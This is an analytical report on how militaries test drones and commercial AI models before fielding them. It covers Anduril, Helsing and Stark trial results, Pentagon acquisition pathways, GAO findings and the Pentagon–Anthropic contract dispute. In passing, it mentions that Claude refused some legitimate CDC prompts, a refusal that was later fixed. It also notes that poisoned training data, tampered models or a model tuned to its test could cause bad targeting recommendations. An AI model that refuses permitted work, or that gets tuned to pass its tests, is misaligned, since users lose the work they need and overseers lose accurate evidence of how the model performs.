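Neither side has published the failure rate needed to judge how serious the problem is, and Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed. Two crashes would be half of the Air Force's Altius flights that month if it made four, but 1% if it made 200. Anduril says that Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours, but it gave no results for those hours, so they don't show how often Altius crashed. The thousands of yearly tests include everything from software checks to flights, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate for any one product.

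Nobody outside Anduril and its customers can therefore tell whether its products fail more often than those of an older firm, or whether they are becoming more reliable. Even a full count of failures would have to be broken down by product version, since a crash in 2023 may have nothing to do with the drone on sale today. The missing data also weakens the company's defense that the failures are "isolated examples", because that is a claim about a rate and only someone who knows the total can check it.

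Some narrower conclusions don't depend on knowing the overall failure rate. Anduril sent its first Ghost model into a war with jamming that the drone wasn't ready for. The drones that crashed at Eglin were also already on the market, although the spokesperson's remark that the company is constantly "proving out new capabilities" may mean that the Air Force was trying something new. On the day of the Eglin demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million. The decision to buy presumably came earlier and can't have depended on the result, but part of the contract was for testing.

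Anduril had said that flying Fury semi-autonomously from the start would let the company "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). The Air Force awarded Anduril a production contract for the aircraft in June 2026. By September, Fury had flown alongside F-35s, but the company was still working toward a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft operating as a team (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). The Air Force therefore committed to production before that demonstration, even though teamwork with fighters is the aircraft's main purpose.

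### The case for frequent tests

Frequent test failures can be useful in developing a weapon. Hart, who was writing a book with Palantir's chief technology officer, argues that testing to failure helped the United States build better weapons faster than the Soviet Union did, and that it is better for a weapon to fail on a test range than in battle.

A simple model shows why the number of flights matters so much. Suppose a new drone has 20 hidden faults, each with a 1% chance of ruining any given flight, and engineers permanently fix each fault the first time it appears. At first, the drone succeeds about 82% of the time. After ten flights, engineers will have fixed about two faults, and the success rate will have risen to 83%. After 200 flights, they will have fixed about 17, and the rate will be 97%. A program that flies every day would reach 200 flights within a year, while one that flies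 once a month would need more than 16 years.

Companies like Anduril are well placed to learn from flight tests and field use. They don't need a program office's approval to fly their own prototypes, their drones are cheap enough to lose, and their engineers can use recorded flight data (telemetry) to work out what went wrong. Anduril says it has kept engineers in Ukraine almost continuously at its own expense, where they watch the drones in use, collect data and push updates. It also reports that 13 US Army units flew its Ghost X drone for more than 1,200 hours in a year. A useful finding came from a user instead of the manufacturer when the Army's 10th Mountain Division told Reuters that Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, heat and high altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold.

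But the model depends on engineers learning from every failure, which takes time. A former worker told WIRED that Anduril sometimes tested Altius so often that the team had not processed the data from one experiment before the next one began. "They can't even learn from the test or take a breath," the person said of the engineers. If each test takes two days to run and three to analyze, the backlog grows by a day each time, and more flights lead to more crashes without teaching engineers much. WIRED's sources disagreed about whether the pressure at the company was unusual or normal for a growing company.

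One successful flight is also not enough to show that a quick repair worked. If a software fault ruins half of all launches, the next launch has a 50% chance of succeeding even if the repair did nothing. The chance of four successes in a row would then be about 6%.

### Helsing and Stark in Kenya, Germany and Ukraine

The effect of a buyer's trials on venture-backed firms is easier to see with two German startups, Helsing and Stark, because several armies tested their products and many of the results leaked. Helsing makes the HX-2 and Stark makes the Virtus. Both are loitering munitions, drones that can wait over an area for a target and then dive into it with a warhead. Stark's investors include Sequoia Capital, Thiel Capital and the NATO Innovation Fund.

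| Trial | HX-2 (Helsing) | Virtus (Stark) |
|---|---|---|
| Munster, Germany, October 2025 | 17 hits in 17 launches | Two misses in two attempts |
| British Army exercise, Kenya, autumn 2025 | 15 launches, no published hit count | Two misses in two attempts |
| German Army trials, late 2025 | "More than 90%" | "More than 90%" |
| Ukraine | Five hits in 14 cases | No figures |
| US Army evaluation, Lithuania, 2026 | 15 hits and two near misses in 17 sorties | No figures |
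| Live-warhead tests, Germany, 2026 | Passed in November | Passed in August |

The Munster figures come from leaks summarized in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova). In one of the Virtus attempts, witnesses told the Financial Times, the drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into woods (cited in The Jerusalem Post). In Kenya, soldiers from a Scottish battalion carried out all but the first of the 15 HX-2 launches, according to *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (Molinelli, 2025). This makes the exercise more realistic than a demonstration by the company's own staff.

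Stark described the exercises as experimental and said it had flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. A successful mission isn't necessarily a hit, so this may be compatible with the reported misses. In December 2025 Carsten Breuer, Germany's top general, said that both drones had destroyed their targets more than 90% of the time in recent tests, but he did not give the number of launches. A drone with a 90% hit rate would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing four times in a row. If both accounts are right, either Stark improved the Virtus quickly or the later tests were easier. Footage from the later trials shows a truck-sized target.

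A Ukrainian document sent to the German defense ministry recorded five hits in 14 cases for the HX-2 drone. According to the document, most of the misses had causes unrelated to Russian air defenses, such as unstable video and a limited ability to acquire targets. In a separate front-line test, only a quarter of the drones launched, reportedly because of mechanical trouble with the catapult. Militarnyi's *WELT* describes both findings, drawing on reporting by the newspaper Welt and by Bloomberg.

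Chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. By the formula used earlier for failure-free trials, 17 hits in 17 launches support a hit rate of at least 87% at 90% confidence, while five hits in 14 rule out a rate above about 56% at the same confidence. The drones, the crews or the conditions must have differed. One possible reason is that some of the drones in Ukraine lacked AI components for guidance and for finding targets, so some soldiers there were not using the same weapon as the testers at Munster. The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*, citing Bloomberg, attributes the claim about missing components to an internal German military presentation.

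Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected its reported findings. It disputed that Ukraine had paused orders and said the unit behind the front-line test had asked for more than 1,000 additional drones. It also claimed a hit rate close to 100% in trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

The US Army's evaluation in Lithuania gives Helsing some independent support. The HX-2 tracked targets with onboard computer vision while under jamming, according to Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania*. If near misses count as misses, it made 15 hits in 17 attempts, which implies a hit rate of at least 72% at 90% confidence. This rate is clearly better than the Ukrainian figure, but organizers limit the jamming on a training range, and Russian forces change their jamming methods.

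### Germany's condition for a large order

The German military, the Bundeswehr, signed contracts for early batches of loitering munitions in April 2025 so that troops could try them. It planned to use the results to decide on larger purchases, Janes reported. Stark remained a candidate despite its misses that October. Days later, news emerged of a plan to spend about €300 million each on drones from Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall, an established arms maker, for a German brigade in Lithuania. DroneXL's *Germany Awards $950M Drone Contract Despite Disastrous Test Results* (2025) gives the total as up to 12,000 drones.

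By January 2026 Rheinmetall had dropped out of the first awards because it could not produce a working demonstrator during the tests, according to DroneXL (2026). This is a point in favor of the startups' model, because the startups had something to test, whatever its faults.

Helsing and Stark got their contracts in February. Parliament lets the Bundeswehr buy their series-produced drones only after the drones pass qualification, and the firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for that process, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Almost all of V in the earlier calculation depends on the buyer's trial, so each company has a strong reason to find faults in its drones before then.

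The live-warhead phase had to show that the drones reliably hit their targets and that the warhead then worked as intended. Virtus completed it in late August and HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The overall qualification was still under way in November. The contracts let development, testing and preparation for service overlap, and they include defined criteria for termination, according to a Bundeswehr press text in CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026). Overlap caused expensive trouble on the F-35, but the government had bought hundreds of those jets before the tests were over, whereas the large order for these drones comes last.

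The condition has limits. The Bundeswehr's announcement gives neither the number of launches nor the pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether the trial resembles the five-launch or the 45-launch row of the table above. The brigade is also due to receive the drones from 2027, which will make it awkward to fail both companies. The condition binds only Germany. In early December 2026 a reconnaissance regiment became the first Danish unit to finish training on the Virtus, according to hartpunkt's *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein* (2026).

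These drones are cheap enough that a demanding trial would be affordable. At €900 million for 12,000, they cost €75,000 each. The drones for a 45-launch trial would cost about €3.4 million, or 1% of a €300 million contract. Showing 99% reliability at 90% confidence would take 230 launches without a failure, and those drones would cost about €17 million, or 6% of the contract. Range time, targets and staff would add to both figures.

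## Rapid prototyping, rapid fielding and the software pathway

Under Germany's attack drone contracts, the large order comes after the qualification tests. In the United States, the acquisition pathway largely determines how much testing happens before troops get a system, which document describes the tests, and what can wait.

### Deadlines and test documents

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.89* (2020), a binding instruction, sets separate testing rules for each pathway. *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) superseded its provisions on operational and live-fire testing, so some of the 2020 details may be out of date.

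| Pathway | Deadline | Main test document | When users get the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent capability | Under two years | Short, tailored test plan | After a quick assessment, with some tests possibly still to come |
| Middle tier: rapid prototyping | Usable prototype within five years | Test strategy that ends in an operational demonstration | When the prototype is good enough to leave with troops |
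| Middle tier: rapid fielding | Production within six months, fielding complete within five years | Test strategy, or an assessment of earlier results | As production units arrive |
| Software | First usable release within a year of funding, then at least one a year | Test strategy that relies heavily on automated tests | With each release |
| Major capability | No general limit | Test and evaluation master plan | Often from early production batches, before full-rate production |

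On every pathway, the operational test office approves the operational test plans of programs on its oversight list, and the military services approve the rest. For some of the largest programs, the under secretary for research and engineering also approves the developmental test plan.

Middle-tier programs can take longer than the five-year limit suggests. Under Pentagon policy, the five years run from the start of the program, and the Pentagon's top acquisition official can waive the limit, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*. Under the statute, which the university reproduces, five years is an objective, and the count starts when officials approve the requirement. A program that starts a year after that approval can therefore take six years by the statute's count without a waiver.

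A rapid prototyping program ends in an operational demonstration. Military personnel run the system through whole missions, with as little help from the contractor as possible. The service's operational testers then write an independent report on what the system can and cannot do. The official deciding on production should receive this report before making the decision.

Rapid fielding leaves little time for new trials, so these programs rely heavily on earlier ones. The Defense Acquisition University explains that a program's acquisition strategy can contain an assessment of past test results instead of a test strategy. As a safeguard, the 2020 instruction requires a rapid fielding test strategy to list the earlier tests it uses and specify the extra testing needed to cover differences between the prototype and the production version. Those differences are hard to identify if the company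 has retrained an AI model since the prototype trials.

The urgent pathway normally requires no test master plan. The Defense Acquisition University's *Urgent Capability Acquisition (UCA)* describes an abbreviated plan covering the schedule, types of test, environment and equipment. The Secretary of Defense can also let a program defer some tests until after fielding if they would unnecessarily delay a capability that troops need. For programs on its oversight list, the operational test office approves a plan for assessing the system after deployment, which should be able to include any deferred tests.

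On the software pathway, the program can use the contractor's test data, and the contractor periodically delivers the scripts and tools needed to run the tests again. Operational testers are supposed to accredit automated test tools as "fit for purpose". Automated tests work well for checking that an update has not broken a map display. Testing a model that recognizes vehicles this way is harder, because the quality of the test depends on its labeled images. If the contractor holds those images and sees the score after every release, it may gradually tune the model to the test without meaning to.

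The standard pathway is slower but has a clearer rule for later changes. Under the 2020 instruction, a service's operational testers must test any upgrade that materially changes the performance of a fielded system.

### GAO's review of the testing rules

In the December 2025 report that criticized traditional testing as reactive, GAO compared the Pentagon's rules with four practices of leading commercial companies. Under these practices, testers help write the acquisition strategy, test in repeated rounds, use the same digital models as the designers, and collect users' feedback throughout. The digital models include digital twins, which are virtual copies of a system, and digital threads, which link data about it from design to use.

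The table summarizes what GAO found in the Pentagon's developmental and operational test policies.

| Practice | Urgent | Middle tier | Software | Major capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers help write the acquisition strategy | Operational policy only | Both policies | Both policies | Operational policy only |
| Repeated rounds of testing | Cybersecurity only | Cybersecurity only | Both policies | Cybersecurity only |
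| Use of digital twins | No requirement | No requirement | Some programs must consider them | No requirement |
| Users' feedback during testing | Both policies | Neither policy | Neither, though acquisition policy requires a user agreement | Neither policy |

The software and urgent pathways did better overall than the middle tier and the standard pathway, which fell short. Those two account for most weapons spending, so the better rules apply to the smaller share. The middle tier's poor result is a little surprising, since Congress created it for speed, but a short deadline evidently doesn't make testing more iterative by itself.

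GAO's criticism about user feedback may be slightly harsh. The 2020 instruction directs middle-tier testers to include users' input in test strategies, and its operational demonstrations have users operate the systems. But it doesn't specify how users' complaints should reach the designers between tests.

GAO found problems in practice as well as in policy. Officials from nearly half of the eight programs whose documents it reviewed had not asked testers for input on the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers depend on acquisition officials to get a contractor's models and data through the contract, which they said had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation. Navy testers said that the system gives program managers little incentive to contact them early, and that many managers put off testing while they deal with other problems.

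Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that, historically, testers usually waited for the final report to be signed before sharing their findings. If signing takes two months and the developer releases software monthly, the report describes a version that is already two releases old.

The Pentagon agreed that its test policies needed updating but said those policies could not determine who helps write an acquisition strategy. The acquisition office would have to change its policy before the test offices could act. The Navy also wanted to wait for the Pentagon to act first. It rejected GAO's proposal for formal user agreements in testing, arguing that its policy already requires programs to consult fleet operators. GAO replied that consulting operators about what to test differs from getting their opinions throughout the tests.

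GAO checked whether the rules and program documents contained the four practices. It did not measure whether programs on the software pathway found more faults or found them sooner. The review is good evidence that the rules for most weapons spending don't require modern testing, but much weaker evidence about how well any particular weapon works.

### AI on the software pathway

Even the software pathway, which did comparatively well in GAO's review, has gaps when the software contains AI. Lugo and Davis looked for them by inventing two programs and tracing each through the pathway's planning phase. One program runs on computers near the front with unreliable connections, and combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other uses conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights. Both face the same rules, so a gap that matters only for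 the targeting program probably relates to AI rather than to the pathway's general vagueness.

They rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent. For the targeting program, it was explicit only on testing and assurance, and partial on data governance, cybersecurity and traceability, lifecycle management, and human oversight. The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner.

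The explicit rating for testing depends on supplemental guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which covers how to set standards for variable outputs and describe the conditions in which a model works. The core rules are less specific, so a program office that misses the supplemental guidance may test a model as if it were conventional software. GAO counted only binding policy, so it would presumably have given less credit for this guidance.

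The gaps in the guidance on data are more basic. Programs must plan to protect their data and obtain the rights to use it, but the guidance does not clearly require them to record where training examples came from, set a standard for the accuracy of labels, or track versions of a dataset. A program might therefore field a good first model and later be unable to retrain it. The guidance also does not clearly require a record linking each release to the data and model that produced it. If the targeting program started to recommend the wrong vehicles, engineers might be unable to tell whether the cause was an attack on the code, poisoned training data or a tampered model.

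Drift, such as a fall in a model's accuracy from 95% to 91% and then to 86%, is a similar problem. The guidance calls for monitoring but sets no standard method for detecting drift and no threshold at which the program must retrain the model. It also doesn't make clear when a retrained model needs a new authorization. Lugo and Davis warn that a program office may treat a major model change as an ordinary software update.

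One author, who has worked in defense acquisition, assigned all of the study's ratings, and no second person checked them independently. The programs are fictional, and the study stops before development begins. Its list of governing documents omits the operational test office's binding 2024 manual on AI, which might have filled some of the gaps or at least made the testing rating less dependent on optional guidance.

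Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the software pathway, with a required data annex and explicit triggers for retraining, rollback and reauthorization. The data annex seems especially worthwhile because the origin of training data is hard to reconstruct later. But it would add to the required documents just as the Pentagon is trying to reduce them.

### The November 2025 reforms

The acquisition overhaul that Hegseth announced in November 2025 renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), by the law firm Covington, reports that the central memo replaces lengthy studies of alternatives with competitive prototyping and cuts program documents to the minimum that statutes require. A test document that only Pentagon policy requires is therefore an obvious candidate for removal.

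The accompanying plan, the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, returns oversight of testing to the military services for most programs. It also creates portfolio acquisition executives, who each manage a group of related programs and directly supervise the specialists who work on them, including testers. An executive whose job is to deliver quickly will therefore supervise people who may have to report that a system isn't ready. The plan also calls for technical experts, who will likewise answer to program leaders, to help reduce the testing needed to certify and accept a weapon.

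The strategy moves middle-tier approvals to the lowest permissible level. It abolishes routine meetings of the advisory boards that reviewed these programs and relies on a data system to flag problems with cost, schedule and performance. Cost and schedule problems are easy to flag, but a performance problem will show up only if someone has run a test that could reveal it.

The strategy also promises better test ranges, more simulation and automated testing, and common data standards so that one service can use another's results. It calls for fewer test managers and more "actual testers". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* reports that the Pentagon will try to keep several companies in competition until initial production. Having a second design lets program officials reject one that fails, when they would otherwise have a strong reason to excuse its faults.

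Some of this is close to what GAO wanted, and GAO encouraged the Navy to use the November memo as a starting point for its own changes. But GAO issued its report too soon after the memo to assess the reforms.

The least convincing proposal is to pay program managers for taking risks that turn out well. Suppose a drone has a 20% chance of containing a serious hidden fault that a test would reveal. A manager who skips the test will look successful 80% of the time and may get a bonus. A manager who runs it delivers later and, one time in five, must also explain a redesign. The reward should depend on whether the risk was sensible given what the manager knew, although that is harder to judge than the outcome.

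The reforms do not override the statutory test requirements for major programs, and the written rules have changed more slowly than the announcements suggest. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists an April 2026 revision of the overall pathway instruction, but no replacement by then for the 2020 or 2024 testing instructions. The bigger immediate change is probably in who supervises testers and how many programs get outside scrutiny.

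### Replicator and Drone Dominance

The Pentagon has pushed for speed especially hard with small drones. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. Replicator directed money and senior officials' attention toward fairly mature products, including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and Anduril's Ghost X, rather than creating a new pathway. By the August 2025 deadline, it had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands.

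Replicator's goal set a number of drones and a deadline, but no standard for how well the drones had to work. The Pentagon kept some of the systems secret and does not seem to have published hit rates or failure rates for the others. Outsiders can therefore judge Replicator's speed but not its testing. Part of the shortfall might reflect good testing, if officials held back drones that performed badly, but outsiders cannot tell that apart from slow production using the delivery count alone.

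The Drone Dominance program gives testing a more central role. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the services to treat small drones as consumables, more like ammunition than aircraft. That December, the Pentagon announced plans to order about $1 billion of drones over four rounds, with competitive fly-offs called Gauntlets. It invited 25 companies to the first, scheduled for February 2026 at Fort Benning, Georgia, where military operators would fly the drones. Up to 12 winners would share orders for 30,000 drones at about $5,000 each. By the last round, five companies would supply 150,000 at about $2,300 each.

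This design has several of the features GAO recommends. Users fly the drones, the tests recur, and a company that does badly can improve its product before the next round. Because the users are military operators, a company can't rely on an expert pilot to mask a difficult control system. As in Germany, orders depend on the results, so companies have a reason to find faults before the tests.

### What a fly-off can show

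A fly-off is very good at eliminating bad drones. A drone that hits its target 20% of the time has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of scoring at least eight hits in ten launches.

It is much worse at ranking good ones. Suppose one drone hits 80% of the time, another hits 70% of the time, and each gets ten independent launches. The better drone will win only about 60% of the time, the worse one will win 22% of the time, and they will tie 18% of the time. Choosing 12 winners from 25 companies is safer than choosing one, because a good drone that has an unlucky day can still be selected.

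High scores are also partly luck. If all 25 companies brought drones with a true hit rate of 80%, there would be a 94% chance that at least one company scored ten out of ten. That company would advertise a perfect record, but its drones would still miss on two of their next ten launches, on average. A second trial for the winners would correct this if the Pentagon judged them only on the new results.

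The results of even a large fly-off apply only to the drones and conditions tested. Hand-built competition drones may work better than those from a new production line, and batteries may weaken after a year in storage. Jamming on a test range is more predictable than in combat.

When a human steers a drone by video all the way to the target, a fly-off mostly tests the aircraft, the radio link and the pilot. If AI software takes over for the final approach, the result depends heavily on which targets and decoys the organizers chose. A company could also add this software in an update after winning, so the fly-off would provide almost no evidence about how well it works.

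If drones are treated as ammunition, armies could partly solve this problem by testing a sample from each batch, as they commonly do with ammunition. If the first order were split equally, each company would supply 2,500 drones worth $12.5 million. Testers could launch 22 drones chosen at random from that batch for about $110,000, less than 1% of the batch's price. If all 22 worked, testers could claim with 90% confidence that the drones the army actually received were at least 90% reliable.

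### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programs under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced the command on September 30, 2026, and wants it to drive the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027, as the target for initial operations. The memo calls for the Pentagon to discuss the command's acquisition authorities with Congress by the end of December and to nominate a commander by January 7.

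The Senate's defense bill would give a robotics command a testing role. If the command gets both that role and the authority to buy drones, it will be judging its own purchases. Under the memo, the defense secretary can delegate "available authorities" to the command if Congress does not pass legislation, so the command could start buying drones before lawmakers decide who should test them. The official mission Vincent quotes covers rapid building, adaptation and cost, but does not mention testing. This omission is weak evidence, since mission statements leave out a lot and the command does not yet exist.

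A central command could also run the same trials for every service and keep all the results in one place, so the Army would not have to rediscover a fault the Marines had already found. To preserve independence, the command could run the trials while the operational test office approves the plans and reports on the results.

### Ukraine's front-line feedback

Ukraine gets much of its evidence about drones from combat. Its military units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and can spend the points on drones and other equipment they choose. In July 2025 Brave1, a government-backed defense technology organization, invited foreign companies to submit products for front-line trials. The companies supply the products and training, and Ukrainian forces use the products and report back.

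No test range can match the conditions in Ukraine, where the jamming is real, the enemy adapts, and soldiers can stop choosing a drone that doesn't work. Anduril's first Ghost drones struggled under these conditions, and the company redesigned them.

Combat data are nevertheless hard to interpret. Suppose expert crews hit 60% of the time with drone A and 70% with drone B, while new crews hit 20% of the time with A and 30% with B. Drone B is better for both groups. But if each drone flies 100 missions, and experts fly 80 of A's and 20 of B's, A will score 52 hits and B 38. An army that looked only at the totals would buy the wrong drone. To avoid this, units need to record who flew each mission and in what conditions, which is hard to do under fire.

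Video also overrepresents successes, because a points system counts confirmed strikes and a drone that fails on its catapult may leave no footage. The Ukrainian unit that reportedly launched only a quarter of its HX-2 drones found a fault that a count of strikes would have missed.

The case for fielding early is nonetheless strong for a country under attack. Suppose Ukraine can get 1,000 drones a month that hit 40% of the time, and three months of work would raise this to 60%. If it uses the drones immediately and the improvement still arrives after three months, it gets 6,600 hits in a year. If it buys none until the improved version is ready, it gets 5,400. Waiting means 1,200 fewer hits, and some of the targets that would have been hit will go on to kill Ukrainian soldiers.

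The answer changes if a failure can hurt the crew. If one launch in 1,000 detonates the warhead early, the first three months would produce about three such accidents. Range trials are a poor way to find a fault this rare, because they would need about 2,300 launches for a 90% chance of seeing it once. Inspecting the fuze and its software before the first shipment would be cheaper and faster, so an army could reasonably require that inspection but leave the hit rate to be improved in use.

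In these trials, the company risks money and its reputation, while soldiers risk being hurt by the product or left without support when it fails. Civilians near the target, who have no say in the trial, may be hit if a drone's software picks the wrong vehicle. Ukrainian units may accept their own risk because the alternative is to fight without the drone. A foreign army that later buys the same product based on those results uses the evidence without having shared the risk. An army at peace has much less justification for issuing untested drones to its troops, because it usually has time to test them first.

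## Buying commercial AI models for military decision aids

The military can set requirements for a missile before anyone builds it, but when it buys a general-purpose AI model, a company has already built the model, mostly for office work, programming and conversation. Millions of civilians have usually tried the model before soldiers get it, but hardly any of them have used it to rank targets or check an air-defense plan. The company tests the model for its own purposes, replaces it every few months and may restrict what customers do with it.

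Three Pentagon programs rely on commercial AI models or plan to. GenAI.mil is a portal that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chat models. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, helps commanders find and prioritize targets, and can use a language model to do so. Agent Network is a project to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it.

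### Who tests at each link

A legal dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced an unusually clear public account of how a commercial model reaches military users. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

Anthropic trains the model and delivers it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Since March 2025, national security users have had their own versions, called Claude Gov, available through other companies' platforms. Before each new version enters operational use, cloud providers and the Pentagon test its security and evaluate it independently. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these evaluations, and it cannot see the prompts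 the Pentagon sends to Claude.

Every new version therefore gets some testing by people who didn't build it. But the court's account doesn't include the number of prompts the evaluators used, the military tasks they covered or the passing score.

Testing the model alone doesn't show whether the whole system works, which is what a commander needs to know. Anthropic can measure the model's general abilities, but it can't see classified tasks. Palantir can check that Maven still runs when a new model replaces the old one, but its contract may not require it to measure how often the resulting target recommendations are right. The officer who reads a recommendation may never learn whether it was correct. Unless a government tester evaluates the combined system, each party can do its own job properly without anyone finding out whether the whole system works.

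Test results for one version of a model may not apply to another. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix this. An agency could also rely on public test results for the commercial model and wrongly assume that a government version had the same safeguards.

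Security approvals are easy to confuse with performance tests. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received high-level cloud security authorizations in June 2025. These approvals concern the protection of sensitive information, not how accurately a model performs tasks such as interpreting satellite images.

### The 30-day deadline

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) tells its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries so that the newest models can be in use within 30 days of public release. This is to be "a primary procurement criterion" for models. Read literally, the strategy requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy new models within 30 days, not to deploy every one. But monthly reports on deployment speed will make it harder to hold a model back.

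The strategy is frank about the tradeoff. It says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Practice has been slower than the 30-day goal. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that in June 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July. It arrived on August 31, along with xAI's Grok, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The approval covered unclassified work and followed what Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, called "months of security testing". The delay suggests that security checks alone can take the full 30 days. It doesn't show that the goal is impossible, because admitting a new vendor probably takes longer than updating a model from one already on the network.

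### How much testing fits into a month

The trial counts from the start of this report give a rough idea of what testers could establish in 30 days, or about 22 working days. Suppose the Pentagon cares about ten tasks, such as summarizing intercepted messages or matching weapons to targets, and an expert needs 20 minutes to judge each answer.

| Reliability claimed, at 90% confidence | Failure-free trials per task | Expert hours for ten tasks | Experts needed to finish in 22 days |
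|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 45 | 150 | 1 |
| 99% | 230 | 767 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 7,673 | 44 |

A month is therefore enough to support a modest claim about a limited set of tasks. If security checks and installation take half the month, the testers need about twice as many experts. Writing 230 realistic, distinct scenarios for each task is harder, and testers have to do it before the model comes out. They can reuse the scenarios for later models as long as vendors never see them.

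But the no-failure rule is too strict for many language-model tasks. A model that is right 97% of the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing 230 trials without an error, yet it may still be useful for drafting or searching. For those tasks, testers should count the errors and check whether the new model is worse than the one it replaces.

That comparison can take more trials than the original test. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 93% means 40% more errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 2,200 trials of each model. Giving both models the same questions can reduce the number.

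The testing also has to be repeated for each new model. If eight vendors each released a model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 to test each year. Testing them on the ten tasks at the 99% standard would take about 24,500 expert hours, or roughly 14 people working full time. At 99.9%, it would take about 136 people, three times the operational test office's authorized civilian staff in January 2026.

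Slower tests would leave the military using older models. Testers could gain time by starting before the public release. The strategy's 30-day deadline runs from that release, so a contract that gave government testers the model a month earlier would let them test for twice as long and still meet the deadline. Vendors may resist sharing an unfinished product, and testers would have to check that the final version was the same as the one they tested.

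### "Any lawful use" and NSPM-11

The January strategy also requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, with a deadline of July 8, 2026. Holland & Knight expects this to create tension with vendors' usual safety guardrails and acceptable-use policies, and suggests some companies may need separate products for the military.

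An "any lawful use" clause settles who decides whether a use is acceptable, but the model may still be unreliable for that use. For example, it may be lawful to have a model translate intercepted messages in a dialect it handles poorly. Anthropic's policy was partly a warning about such limits, since it ruled out "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". When the Pentagon removes such restrictions, its own testers have to find out where the model is unreliable. A vendor could give them the same information in a test report without having any say over how the military uses the model. "Any lawful use" contracts would be safer if they required such a report.

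The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, sets a broader policy for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security users. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first, but assurance is still one of the memorandum's four pillars. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test and evaluate them rigorously. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on.

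Critics have overstated the gaps in NSPM-11. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says the memorandum requires new models to be deployed within a month and doesn't identify an office responsible for assurance. The one-month deadline is in the January strategy, while NSPM-11 asks for the newest models "without delay". The memorandum also required the defense secretary, working through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard testing methods and a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance within 120 days, by October 3, 2026.

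Kane and Chaudhry have a stronger case when they say that the memorandum directs no funding to this work. It also doesn't specify who must test a particular model, or who can stop a deployment if the results are bad. Some of the methods may be classified. If so, outsiders won't be able to judge how demanding they are.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall, the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

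Anthropic restricted the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare mainly because of concerns about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this use, given the harm a mistake could cause. He said the company based its proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Its objection to surveillance was partly technical too, but the company also judged that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

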